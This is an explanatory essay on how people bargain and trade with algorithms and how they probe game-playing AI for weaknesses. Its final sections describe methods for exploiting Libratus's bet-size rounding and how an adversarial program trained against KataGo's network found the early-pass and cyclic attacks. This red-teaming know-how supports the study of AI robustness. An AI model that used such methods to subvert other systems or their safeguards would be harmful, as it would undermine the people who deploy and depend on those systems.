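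A third of the students played each other. Another third played GPT-5.4, a language model given only the rules and the history of the current round. These students knew that the model's points would not count towards anyone's pay. The rest also played GPT-5.4, but with a 50% chance that their own pay would depend on what an AI agent had earned in the same role against someone else. Fu and colleagues left these students to work out that points they conceded to the AI might go to another participant.

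| Opponent | Average opening offer by a student | Even splits among 130 offers | Offers below 50 that students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a participant | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

The students offered the AI less than they offered each other, and their average offer to it did not rise when a person could benefit from its earnings. As responders, they accepted unfair offers from the AI and from each other about equally often, except that they accepted almost every offer from the AI when a person could benefit.

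Students may have offered the machine less because they cared less about it or because they were testing how little it would accept. Those who played the AI were slightly more likely to say afterwards that they had probed for the lowest offer their opponent would accept, though the difference was only marginally significant. Offers fell by about 0.9 points a round in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them, so students do not seem to have learned to lower their offers to the AI any faster. Probing should work better against the AI, since every AI opponent was GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. When its points went to nobody, GPT-5.4 accepted 82.9% of offers below 50, close to the students' own rate, so it was not especially easy to exploit.

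People also offered a machine less in a far larger experiment. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play several games, including the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers offered 4.81 out of 10 units when the responder was a person and 4.53 when it was ChatGPT. Each participant in this comparison made the two decisions side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the responders differently.

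As a share of the pot, the gap was about 3% in this experiment, 3.5% in Fu and colleagues' and 6% in the three-player game. The third player may explain the larger gap, because a proposer facing both a machine and a person needs only one of them to accept, and so can do without the machine's agreement, which a proposer facing only a machine needs. In Godazgar and colleagues' data, the offer gap was about 0.80 points when the two opponents had different labels and 0.49 points, or 4% of the pot, when they had the same label. The second figure is weaker evidence because it compares different groups.

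### Unfair offers from a machine

The AI made an opening offer of 40 points in 253 of its 260 turns as first proposer. A student could not gain by rejecting this offer, because even keeping all 100 points at the second stage would leave only 40 after the discount. Yet students rejected 14% of the unfair offers from an AI whose earnings went to nobody. In the formula from the first section, turning down 40 points to deny the other side 60 makes sense only if α, the weight on the other side's payoff, is below −0.67, which would mean strong spite towards a program. More likely, some people object to an unfair split whoever proposes it, which the formula leaves out.

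Studies disagree about whether people object more or less when the proposer is a machine. In *Money talks*, a small brain-imaging experiment, participants rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% from computers. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the opposite over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. When an offer gave participants less than half, they rejected it more often if it came from an AI, and reported feeling worse about it. They were also less likely to reject an offer of more than half if it came from an AI, which fits the lower concern for machines in the cooperation games. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, participants demanded at least 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person, a tiny difference in the same direction as Borthakur and colleagues' result.

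People may find a low offer easier to accept from a program because it seems less to blame, but they also have less reason to let a program keep the larger share. Students in Fu and colleagues' study reported less anger and disappointment with the AI than with people, and in the last five rounds they accepted unfair offers from it significantly more often. Fu and colleagues suggest that players increasingly read unfair human offers as deliberate. A simpler explanation is that the students could get used to the AI's near-constant offer of 40, while human offers varied.

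The evidence so far suggests that how researchers present the machine does not decide which reaction prevails in bargaining, although it did in Ferraz and Houf's auctions. In *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues described the algorithm as imitating people or as maximising its gains, or gave no explanation. Participants generally treated all three alike, and treated none of them differently from a human opponent. Overall, in two-party bargaining, the AI label has no dependable effect on what people will accept, but it fairly consistently lowers their offers by a small amount.

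### When a person receives the machine's earnings

Godazgar and colleagues told half of their groups that the group might include AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The pay gap was £0.160 under the first description and £0.148 under the second. This result seems to conflict with the rise in acceptance from 86.0% to 97.6% in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

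The conflict is partly statistical. In the three-player game, the confidence interval is compatible with the delegate description cutting the gap by up to £0.084, more than half of it, or widening it by up to £0.069. A test designed to show that any difference was negligible narrowly missed its threshold. The opening offers may also show an effect. Players labelled Human offered an AI agent 0.93 points less than they offered a Human, and an AI delegate 0.68 points less, but the difference between agent and delegate was not tested.

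The experiments' findings are also more consistent than the headline results suggest. The beneficiary did not raise average offers in Osaka, and the pay gap in the three-player game began with low offers. The beneficiary did change how people in Osaka responded to unfair offers, but the three-player game has no close equivalent to that decision. A responder who rejects 40 points wipes out much or all of the other side's 60, and when there is a beneficiary, that loss may fall on a person. A player who ignores an AI's proposal on the grid destroys only the value lost to delay, because the points remain available for another deal.

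Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers held back in their offers to a machine, even when they knew a person would be paid, because player 1's strong position outweighed any concern for the beneficiary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because describing the machine as a delegate did not clearly help in the three-player game either, where no position had a built-in advantage. Beliefs about the machine could explain both results. Someone who thinks an AI will settle for less has the same reason to offer less whether or not the AI has an owner. Neither experiment measured what people thought the machine would accept.

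Dvorak and colleagues' experiment suggests that people also care less about equality when an AI bargains for a real person. ChatGPT always decided for a participant who received the earnings, yet proposers still offered it less. In a questionnaire, people reported caring less about equality when an AI decided on the other person's behalf (2.99 against 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). Letting owners adapt ChatGPT to their preferences by answering seven questions did not restore payoffs, and participants doubted that the adapted model represented its owner adequately. The results show that having a human beneficiary does not remove the penalty, but they can't show whether it reduces it, because every version of the experiment included one.

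A partial reduction would fit Ozkes and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person, but it would not explain why acceptance in Osaka rose well above the 85.3% between two students. If the beneficiary had only made people treat the AI like a person, acceptance should have stayed near that figure. Blame is a better explanation, because rejecting a student's unfair offer punishes the student who made it, but when the offer comes from the AI, the loss falls on a randomly chosen participant who had no part in it.

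On this account, responders should be less forgiving towards a company's negotiating program, because the company chose to use it and set its goals. Dvorak and colleagues' results weakly support this. Many of their participants had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT, and responders were no more lenient with it than with people. The Osaka result also rests on few decisions, 18 rejections against 3, with 26 students in each group. On the other hand, the payment rule halved the students' stake in their own points, so they lost less by rejecting an offer and should have rejected more often.

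People who delegate to an AI have an incentive to hide it. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study treated a partner of unknown type like a person, even though they expected others to delegate. They delegated 41% of their own decisions when nobody could tell, and 38% when the other side would know.

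## Trading against algorithms

Beliefs about the other side matter even more in trading than in bargaining. Someone who buys a share to sell it an hour later cares less about what it is worth than about what others will pay, which depends on their own expectations.

### Guessing what a machine will guess

Economists study this chain of expectations with a guessing game. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so 33 looks like the winning number. A player who expects the others to work this out names 22, and more of the same reasoning leads to 15, 10, 7 and eventually 0. (In a small group a player's own number also moves the average, which changes the steps but not where they end.)

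The reasoning also works without a starting point of 50. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7 and it makes no sense to name a higher number. If nobody goes above 66, the target can't exceed 44, then 29, and eleven such steps lead to 0. Zero is therefore the equilibrium, but it is a poor choice against people who stop reasoning early. In a group of three where the other two name 20 and 30, a player who names 0 brings the target to about 11 and loses to the player who named 20.

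The game also separates the effect of players' beliefs from the effect of concern for their opponents. The prize is fixed, so whatever one player wins, the others lose. A player who values the others' winnings at any fraction α below 1 of their own should therefore choose the same number as a purely selfish player. If people guess differently against machines, it is probably because they expect machines to guess differently from people.

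In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game for £3 in groups of three, first with two other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against each other and 23 against the language models. Half chose a lower number against the models, and just over a third chose a higher one, with average changes of 18 and 7 points respectively. Three students chose zero against other students, and 11 did against the models. Leaving out the zeros cuts the gap between the averages from 6 points to about 3.

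Students who were good at strategic reasoning were more likely to choose zero against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified them partly with a two-player version of the game, where zero cannot lose because the lower number always wins. Many people miss this. The students who saw it and whose other answers were consistent made up a sixth of the sample but more than a third of those who chose zero against the models. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the groups is only marginally significant and the paper gives the number of strong reasoners as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

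Six of the 11 students who chose zero said the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else, so that all three players could share the prize, a reason the researchers had not expected. Sharing would not increase the group's total winnings, since the prize is £3 however many players win it. One student expected the two models to cooperate at least with each other. That belief would matter more in three-player bargaining, where two parties can shut out the third.

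Some of the shift may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already tried several versions of the game before the relevant round against people, the averages differed by 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant, although zeros were still about three times as common against the models. The instructions also called the opponents "advanced" language models. Ferraz and Houf's auctions showed how much such a description can matter, so the label "AI" alone might have had a smaller effect.

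The students who expected equilibrium play were wrong about these models. Both ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2) named 50, so any guess below 50 won the whole prize. Even a guess of 0 won, because it brought the average to 33 and the target to 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The mistake cost the students nothing, but misjudging how a program will trade in a market can be expensive.

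### Asset markets where an algorithm might be present

In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015), groups of six people traded shares over 15 one-minute rounds. At the end of each round, every share paid a random dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of laboratory money, averaging 24. A share's fundamental value is the average total of its remaining dividends, so it starts at 15 × 24 = 360 and falls by 24 each round. Participants could see a table of these values. Even so, prices in such markets typically start below the fundamental value, climb well above it and crash towards the end.

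A trader can knowingly overpay for a share in the hope of reselling it for more. With ten rounds left, a share is worth 240, and a trader who doesn't like gambling on dividends would pay 300 only for that reason. The plan is riskier if some of the possible buyers are programs that can calculate what the share is worth.

Farjam and Kirchkamp told traders in 12 markets that everyone was human, and traders in another 24 that an algorithm might be taking part. This was true, since half of the 24 did contain one, but the main comparison uses only the 12 that did not, so the difference between the two groups comes from what the traders expected. To make those expectations more alike, the researchers first showed everyone a word cloud of how earlier participants thought an algorithm would trade. Participants also knew that a person would receive the algorithm's earnings, which limited the role of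 concern for the other side.

In experimental markets, prices stayed closer to fundamental value when traders thought an algorithm might be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp estimated odds of 20,000 to 1 in favor of this expectation reducing bubbles, though the figure depends on their statistical model and on data from 24 markets of young men, mostly students in Jena. They found weaker evidence that prices jumped less from one trade to the next (odds of about 7 to 1) and that people traded faster (about 3 to 1).

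Traders may have expected algorithms to be more rational, or they may have found a market with machines less exciting, and excitement is known to feed bubbles. Two earlier experiments that Farjam and Kirchkamp describe make the first explanation plausible. Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan obtained smaller bubbles by reminding traders that everyone else had answered the same questions about how the market works. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa found no bubbles when one person traded with five programs that were known to buy and sell at fundamental value, though such programs would hold the price down whatever the person believed.

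Other experiments found the opposite effect or none. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, found that when algorithms might be present, traders' initial price forecasts were further from fundamental value, their forecasts were more volatile, and they waited longer to place their first orders. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues call the evidence mixed in their review, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*. They report that Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found no effect from announcing that a program might trade on price differences between two markets. Grossklags and Schmidt, by contrast, found that prices were more accurate when people knew such a program was trading than when they did not. Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that only the informed traders in that experiment had received an explanation of algorithms,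 which could by itself have changed their behaviour.

The results may differ because the traders imagined different algorithms. Jacob Leal and Hanaki studied the possible presence of market makers and of programs that place misleading orders. Traders who suspect manipulation have reason to distrust prices, while those who expect a rational program have reason not to bet on a bubble. An experiment that changed only the description of the algorithm could test this.

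Knowing that a program is present doesn't help people much if they don't know what it does. Bao and colleagues describe two experiments by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a program pushed up the price of a share by repeatedly outbidding everyone, then sold its holding. Participants knew that the program was present but not how it traded. The program distorted the price when the share was worth little, although it usually lost money in the first experiment.

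Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that regulators could reduce bubbles by stressing to traders that they share the market with algorithms. This would work only while traders believed that algorithms keep prices near fundamental value, and algorithms don't always do this. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants could use trading robots while also trading by hand. Mispricing was as large and as frequent as with manual trading alone, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider early in the experiment.

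Programs that learn to trade may also be hard to predict by putting oneself in their place. Dou et al. (2025) argue that AI trading relies on pattern recognition and is not influenced by beliefs about other traders' beliefs, so theories of human behaviour are a poor guide to it. If this is right, watching how such a program reacts would often be more useful than the step-by-step reasoning of the guessing game.

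### The Oslo day traders

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, made money by watching a simple trading program. In late 2007 and early 2008, each noticed that someone's prices for certain rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange moved automatically after every trade, however small. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in their case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), they inferred from this pattern that they were dealing with a computer. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported.

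The program belonged to Timber Hill, a market maker. Market makers offer to buy and sell the same share throughout the day, and earn the difference between the two prices. They have good reason to raise both prices after someone buys, because the buyer may know something that makes the share worth more. A large purchase is usually stronger evidence than a small one, but Timber Hill's program raised its prices regardless of how many shares it had sold.

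The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow those in the judgment. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Trader's move | Trader's cash | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares at 100 | −200,000 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buys 10 shares at a time at 100.50, 101, 101.50, 102 and 102.50 | −5,075 | 102 | 103 |
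| Sells 1,000 shares at 102 | +102,000 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sells 1,050 shares at 101.50 | +106,575 | 101 | 102 |

The trader ends up with no shares and a profit of 3,500 kroner before brokerage fees. Without the five small purchases, the trader would have had to sell the 2,000 shares back at 99.50 and then 99, for a loss of 1,500 kroner. The 50 extra shares cost 5,075 kroner and sell for the same amount at 101.50, so pushing up the price costs nothing in this example. If the program had instead moved its prices by half a krone for every 1,000 shares traded, those 50 shares would have raised them by only 0.025 kroner.

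Larsen and Veiby also ran the cycle in reverse. They sold a large block, pushed the price down with small sales and bought the shares back. In both versions, they had to finish before other traders could disturb the pattern, often within a few minutes, and they sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances of manipulation and Larsen with 30. Veiby grossed 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, an average of about 5,500 kroner per instance. Police counted more than 2,200 transactions, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*. The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 one of the shares swung so much that the exchange suspended trading. Larsen later said the trouble began when he placed some larger trades because he was bored in Florida, waiting for his family to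 wake up.

The traders recognised the program by the same behaviour that they exploited. Nobody told them that they faced a machine, so the case doesn't measure the effect of being told.

### From conviction to acquittal

In October 2010 the Oslo district court sentenced Veiby to 120 days in prison and Larsen to 90 days, both suspended. It also confiscated 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen. An appeal court acquitted both men a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittals by three votes to two in May 2012.

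By then much of the public sided with the traders. Norway's trading community had come to see them as Robin Hood figures, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. A journalist who followed the trial attributed the sympathy partly to Larsen's charm and partly to the unpopularity of trading algorithms, which some people thought gave big financial firms an unfair advantage.

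Norwegian law prohibited trades that gave misleading signals about supply, demand or price, as well as trades that secured an artificial price. Both the majority and the minority of the Supreme Court held that Larsen and Veiby's conduct fell under the wording of both prohibitions. The two had made their small trades to cause a price swing, whereas ordinary speculators try to profit from swings. It did not matter that the trades were real, or that the artificial prices lasted only minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011, in a case about a price that lasted one second, that an artificial price need not last for any particular time.

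The acquittal rested on a general principle of Norwegian criminal law, under which courts do not punish conduct that fits the wording of a prohibition if lawmakers did not mean to cover it. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, gave the example of an investor who splits a large order into small ones to avoid driving up the price. Splitting the order gives a misleading impression of demand, but it is normal practice and nobody prosecutes it. To decide whether the principle also protected Larsen and Veiby, she looked mainly at how market participants regarded their conduct and whether it could have harmed the market.

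Several things counted against the two traders. They had clearly meant to manipulate the price, they had no respectable purpose beyond profit, and regulations named quickly reversed price changes as a warning sign. In their favour, the court-appointed experts and several market participants said such trading was widely accepted. The traders had acted openly and given no false information, and Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which removed an inefficiency from the market. They were also small traders who mostly bought less than Timber Hill was offering at each price, so the experts thought other traders would not have taken the purchases as a sign that the share was too cheap.

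Webster also reasoned that a firm may sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from its predictable behaviour, because a better program would cost more than the losses. She was wary of using criminal law to restrict how other investors adapt to a program the firm has chosen to run, though she reached her conclusion with some doubt.

Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, thought creating an artificial price purely to profit from it could not be legitimate. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the financial regulator, but they exploited it until the authorities caught them. He also rejected the comparison with taking advantage of a bad trader. A person who traded as the program did would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program continued until the people responsible for it discovered the error. The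 false prices therefore kept returning for months. They may also have affected others, since the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a Norwegian bank, contacted the exchange several times about swings in one of the shares that were affecting the bank's products.

Both sides made reasonable arguments about incentives. Reporting the flaw to the regulator could have removed it without months of artificial prices, which weakens the majority's argument about efficiency. But if exploiting a badly designed program were a crime, its owner would have less reason to improve it, and other investors would have to worry about trading with it at all. The weight each argument deserves depends largely on whether anyone other than the owner is harmed, and the court had little evidence of such harm.

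The ruling depended on small trades, real transactions and limited harm, so it doesn't give traders a general licence to manipulate algorithms. It also interpreted rules based on a 2003 EU directive, and courts may decide differently under later rules. Larsen's lawyer was disappointed that the court had not clarified the law further. Larsen told the Financial Times that he was still beating algorithms. He said UBS had recently forgotten to set a lower price limit on one of its programs, which let him buy some shares cheaply, and that he refused when the bank phoned to ask him to reverse the trade.

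### Decoy orders in the Coscia case

Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, also profited from how other people's algorithms reacted, but he did it by placing orders he intended to cancel. Congress had made this practice, known as spoofing, a crime in 2010. The details of his scheme come from *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

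Coscia commissioned two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011 to place small orders on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. In one sequence, he wanted to sell five copper contracts at 32,755 in the exchange's price units, which was above the market price. His program placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. This looked like rising demand, and he sold his five contracts at 32,755. He then offered to buy five contracts at 32,750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts at 32,770 and 32,765. These suggested plentiful supply, and he bought his five contracts at 32,750. The program cancelled the large orders immediately afterwards.

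The sequence took about two thirds of a second and earned Coscia the smallest possible price step on each contract. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. Firms that traded with him described their losses at the trial. One lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, another lost $10,000 in an hour, and a third put its total in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The programmer who built the system testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". He believed the aim was to get other algorithms to react. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as anyone filled part of them, or once the small orders had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.

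Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so the law gave no clear way to distinguish him from the rest. The Seventh Circuit distinguished him by what he intended when he placed the orders. A trader may lawfully place an order that cancels itself unless someone fills it at once, because the trader wants it to be filled, whereas Coscia wanted his large orders to move the price and then disappear. The court upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence.

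### Where the law draws the line

Neither court treated merely predicting an algorithm and profiting from its reactions as a crime. Webster noted that much ordinary trading consists of anticipating what others will do and adapting to it. The defendants' guilt also did not depend on whether the victim was a machine. Coscia's orders would have been just as deceptive to a person, if a person could have read them in a fraction of a second.

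Larsen and Veiby differed from Coscia most clearly in their orders. They wanted their purchases to go through, paid for the shares and risked being unable to sell them at a profit, whereas Coscia displayed a willingness to trade that he did not have. The Norwegians' small purchases would not count as spoofing under the American definition, which requires an intention to cancel the order before it is filled. An American court might still have convicted them, because the same body of law prohibits price manipulation more generally.

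The distinction is less clear in Norway, where even the majority thought that the small purchases could mislead the market. The traders escaped punishment because of the circumstances, few of which would have helped Coscia, who concealed his intentions, traded on a huge scale and took money from several firms.

It also matters who can fix the problem and how the fix affects other traders. Timber Hill could protect itself by making its prices respond to the size of a trade, and everyone else could go on trading as before. The firms that lost money to Coscia had programs that treated large orders as evidence of supply and demand, which they usually are. If those firms had responded by ignoring large orders, honest traders would have found it harder to signal that they wanted to trade, and prices would have reflected less information. This is a good reason to punish decoy orders even when the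 immediate victim is a firm that could have programmed its software to guard against them.

Automation makes the American test of intent harder to apply. Prosecutors could show what Coscia intended because he had told a programmer what he wanted and the programs contained explicit rules for avoiding trades. A program that learned by trial and error that decoy orders are profitable might contain no such rules, and its owner might never have asked for them. The Norwegian rules focused mainly on a trade's effect on the market because lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove. Rules like these would be easier to apply to such a program.

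## Searching for weaknesses in poker, Dota 2 and Go programs

The Oslo traders came across a program's mistake while trading. In three well-known contests, people knew from the start that they faced a program and set out to find its mistakes. Four poker professionals spent 20 days in January 2017 looking for weaknesses in the program Libratus, and lost heavily. Thousands of Dota 2 players tried to beat OpenAI Five over three days in April 2019, and won 42 of 7,257 games. From 2022, researchers looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program to defeat it, and that program beat KataGo almost every time.

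Each of these past results applies to a particular version of a program. KataGo's developers have kept improving it, so the account of Go below also covers later versions and the attacks on them.

### Unusual bets and nightly repairs in poker

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. A hand has up to four rounds of betting, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

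The freedom to choose any bet size makes no-limit poker far too large to solve completely. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm estimate that the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, many of them nearly identical. They therefore calculated an approximate equilibrium for a smaller game with a limited set of bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot (the chips already bet). If an opponent bets an amount outside this set, a program can treat it as the nearest amount in the set. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the best response to $150 is probably quite different from the best response to $100 or $200.

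An invented example shows how an opponent can profit from the rounding. Suppose the pot holds $100, no more betting will follow, and the opponent's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose. The opponent bets, and the program either calls (matches the bet to see the cards) or folds (gives up the pot). A bluff with a losing hand gains $100 if the program folds and costs the amount of the bet if it calls. To make bluffs worthless on average, the program should call a bet of b dollars with probability 100/(100 + b), which is 50% for $100 and 33.3% for $200. If those are the only two sizes on its menu, an opponent can bet amounts in between:

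| Actual bet | Program treats it as | Program calls | It should call | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $100 | 50% | 41.7% | A winning hand earns an average of $70 from calls instead of $58.33 |
| $160 | $200 | 33.3% | 38.5% | A bluff earns an average of $13.33 instead of nothing |

The opponent should therefore bet $140 with winning hands and $160 with losing ones. A program with a fixed policy would not adjust.

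Brown and Sandholm tested a program on a small version of poker with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the program's strategy. When the program rounded the missing bet to a size in its strategy, it was exploitable by 1.465 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) When it instead calculated a new response to the exact bet during play, the figure fell to 0.119.

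Libratus made such calculations in the last two rounds of betting and sometimes earlier. In the first two rounds it usually followed a strategy that Brown and Sandholm had calculated in advance, and it rounded unusual bets to sizes included in that strategy. The strategy included many bet sizes for these rounds, which kept the rounding errors small, but the professionals could still look for them.

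The four professionals spent hours each night reviewing the day's hands, according to *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017). They shared what they found, even though they were competing with each other for prize money. The organisers guaranteed each of them $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer of the four.

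Libratus also updated its strategy overnight. After each day's play, a part of the program called the self-improver took the bet sizes that the four players had used most in the first round of betting and ranked them by how often they occurred and how far they were from the nearest size already in the strategy. It then picked three, about as many as the supercomputer could handle in 24 hours, and calculated responses to them. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the new bet size and its response to the strategy. Aupperlee reports that large weaknesses sometimes took more than a day to fix.

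To repair Libratus's strategy, the self-improver mostly calculated responses that would be sound against anyone, rather than targeting the professionals' weaknesses. A program that changes its play to exploit an opponent's habits can be exploited in return, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper. One type of repair was riskier because it assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size, so Libratus used it only against players who chose that size most of the time.

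This design also turned the professionals' teamwork against them. The self-improver added up the bets of all four players, so a trick that one found and the other three copied would reach the front of the queue for repair. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* points out that the professionals were, in effect, showing Libratus where it was weak.

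Sandholm says in the same article that the professionals began to bet more aggressively early in each hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. Kasparov had similarly chosen openings that kept the two sides' pieces apart. But the early rounds were also the rounds in which Libratus's play was being repaired. In later rounds, Libratus made all its bets larger or smaller by a random amount of up to 8%. Sandholm notes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that changing the bet sizes after every hand made the program hard to play against.

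After 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, or 0.147 big blinds per hand, and had beaten each of the four professionals. One of them, Dong Kim, told Aupperlee that they had been "one step behind Libratus every day". Whenever they thought they had found a weakness, either Libratus fixed it or it had never existed.

Luck can easily make poker players think they have found a weakness that isn't there. The statistical significance that Brown and Sandholm report implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the whole match, and about 180 thousandths for one day's 6,000 hands. The daily figure is larger than Libratus's average winning margin. If the margin was the same throughout, the professionals would have finished ahead on about one day in five by luck alone. A new strategy that they tried on only some of the hands would have been even harder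 to judge.

It is also hard to judge how much the repairs helped, since the professionals never played a version of Libratus without them. The program might have won comfortably even without repairs, because its calculations left few weaknesses to exploit in the later rounds.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, did not change while people searched it for weaknesses. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a structure in each other's base, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. The program consisted of five neural networks, one for each hero, that had learned mainly by playing against themselves. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions of the game's main tournament, despite OG's attempts to exploit its weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

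OpenAI then let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April. It switched off the program's learning for the trial, so everyone faced the same version. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42. (GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, but with 42 losses only the higher figure fits the percentage in its title.)

The first human victory came after 459 games, just over six hours into the trial. After 1,000 games, only three teams had won. If each won once, humans won 0.3% of games overall, with no wins in the first 459 and a rate of about 0.6% in the rest. Players learning from each other would produce such a rise, but with so few wins it could easily be due to chance, and better teams may also have joined later.

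Dota 2 players pooled what they found. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had teamed up and was "cataloging every weakness". Some players streamed their games on Twitch, where about 486,000 people watched. Because the program could not learn, a successful trick stayed useful, so teams repeated their own and any team that watched could use them too.

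One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human victories. WIN.gg says that this team and one other seemed to have figured out the best strategy against the program, but does not describe it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

Few others managed to copy whatever the team was doing, and only three teams won three games in a row. Of the players who beat the program, 63% belonged to Immortal, the game's top rank. The winning strategy therefore probably required a lot of skill, whereas two day traders could exploit the mistake in Timber Hill's program with a few small orders. Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on bots with hand-written rules.

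This made him more confident that future AI systems could be made hard to subvert. The trial is weak evidence for that. It lasted three days, and players spent an average of two and a half hours on it. OpenAI Five could handle only 18 of the game's 115 heroes, so players had fewer ways to put it in unfamiliar situations. GamesBeat also reports that its games against people in the trial totaled 10.7 years of game time, about as much as it generated in 12 minutes of training. People explored so little by comparison that an automated search might have found many more weaknesses.

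### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Researchers ran such an automated search on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program whose only task was to beat the Go program KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. They had to be able to feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but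 did not need to see how the network worked inside.

The researchers' first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to block this strategy, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new adversary against the protected version, it learned a different strategy, now known as the cyclic attack.

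An expert's analysis of one game shows how the attack works. The adversary played white.

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo already estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning that it could not escape capture. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
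3. KataGo surrounded the small group. In doing so, it formed a ring of stones that looped around and connected to itself.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves.
5. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, lost the ring and with it the game.

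KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing the colour of a single stone to break the loop. The change barely affected the real state of the game, but it drastically altered the assessments of many versions of KataGo.

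Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

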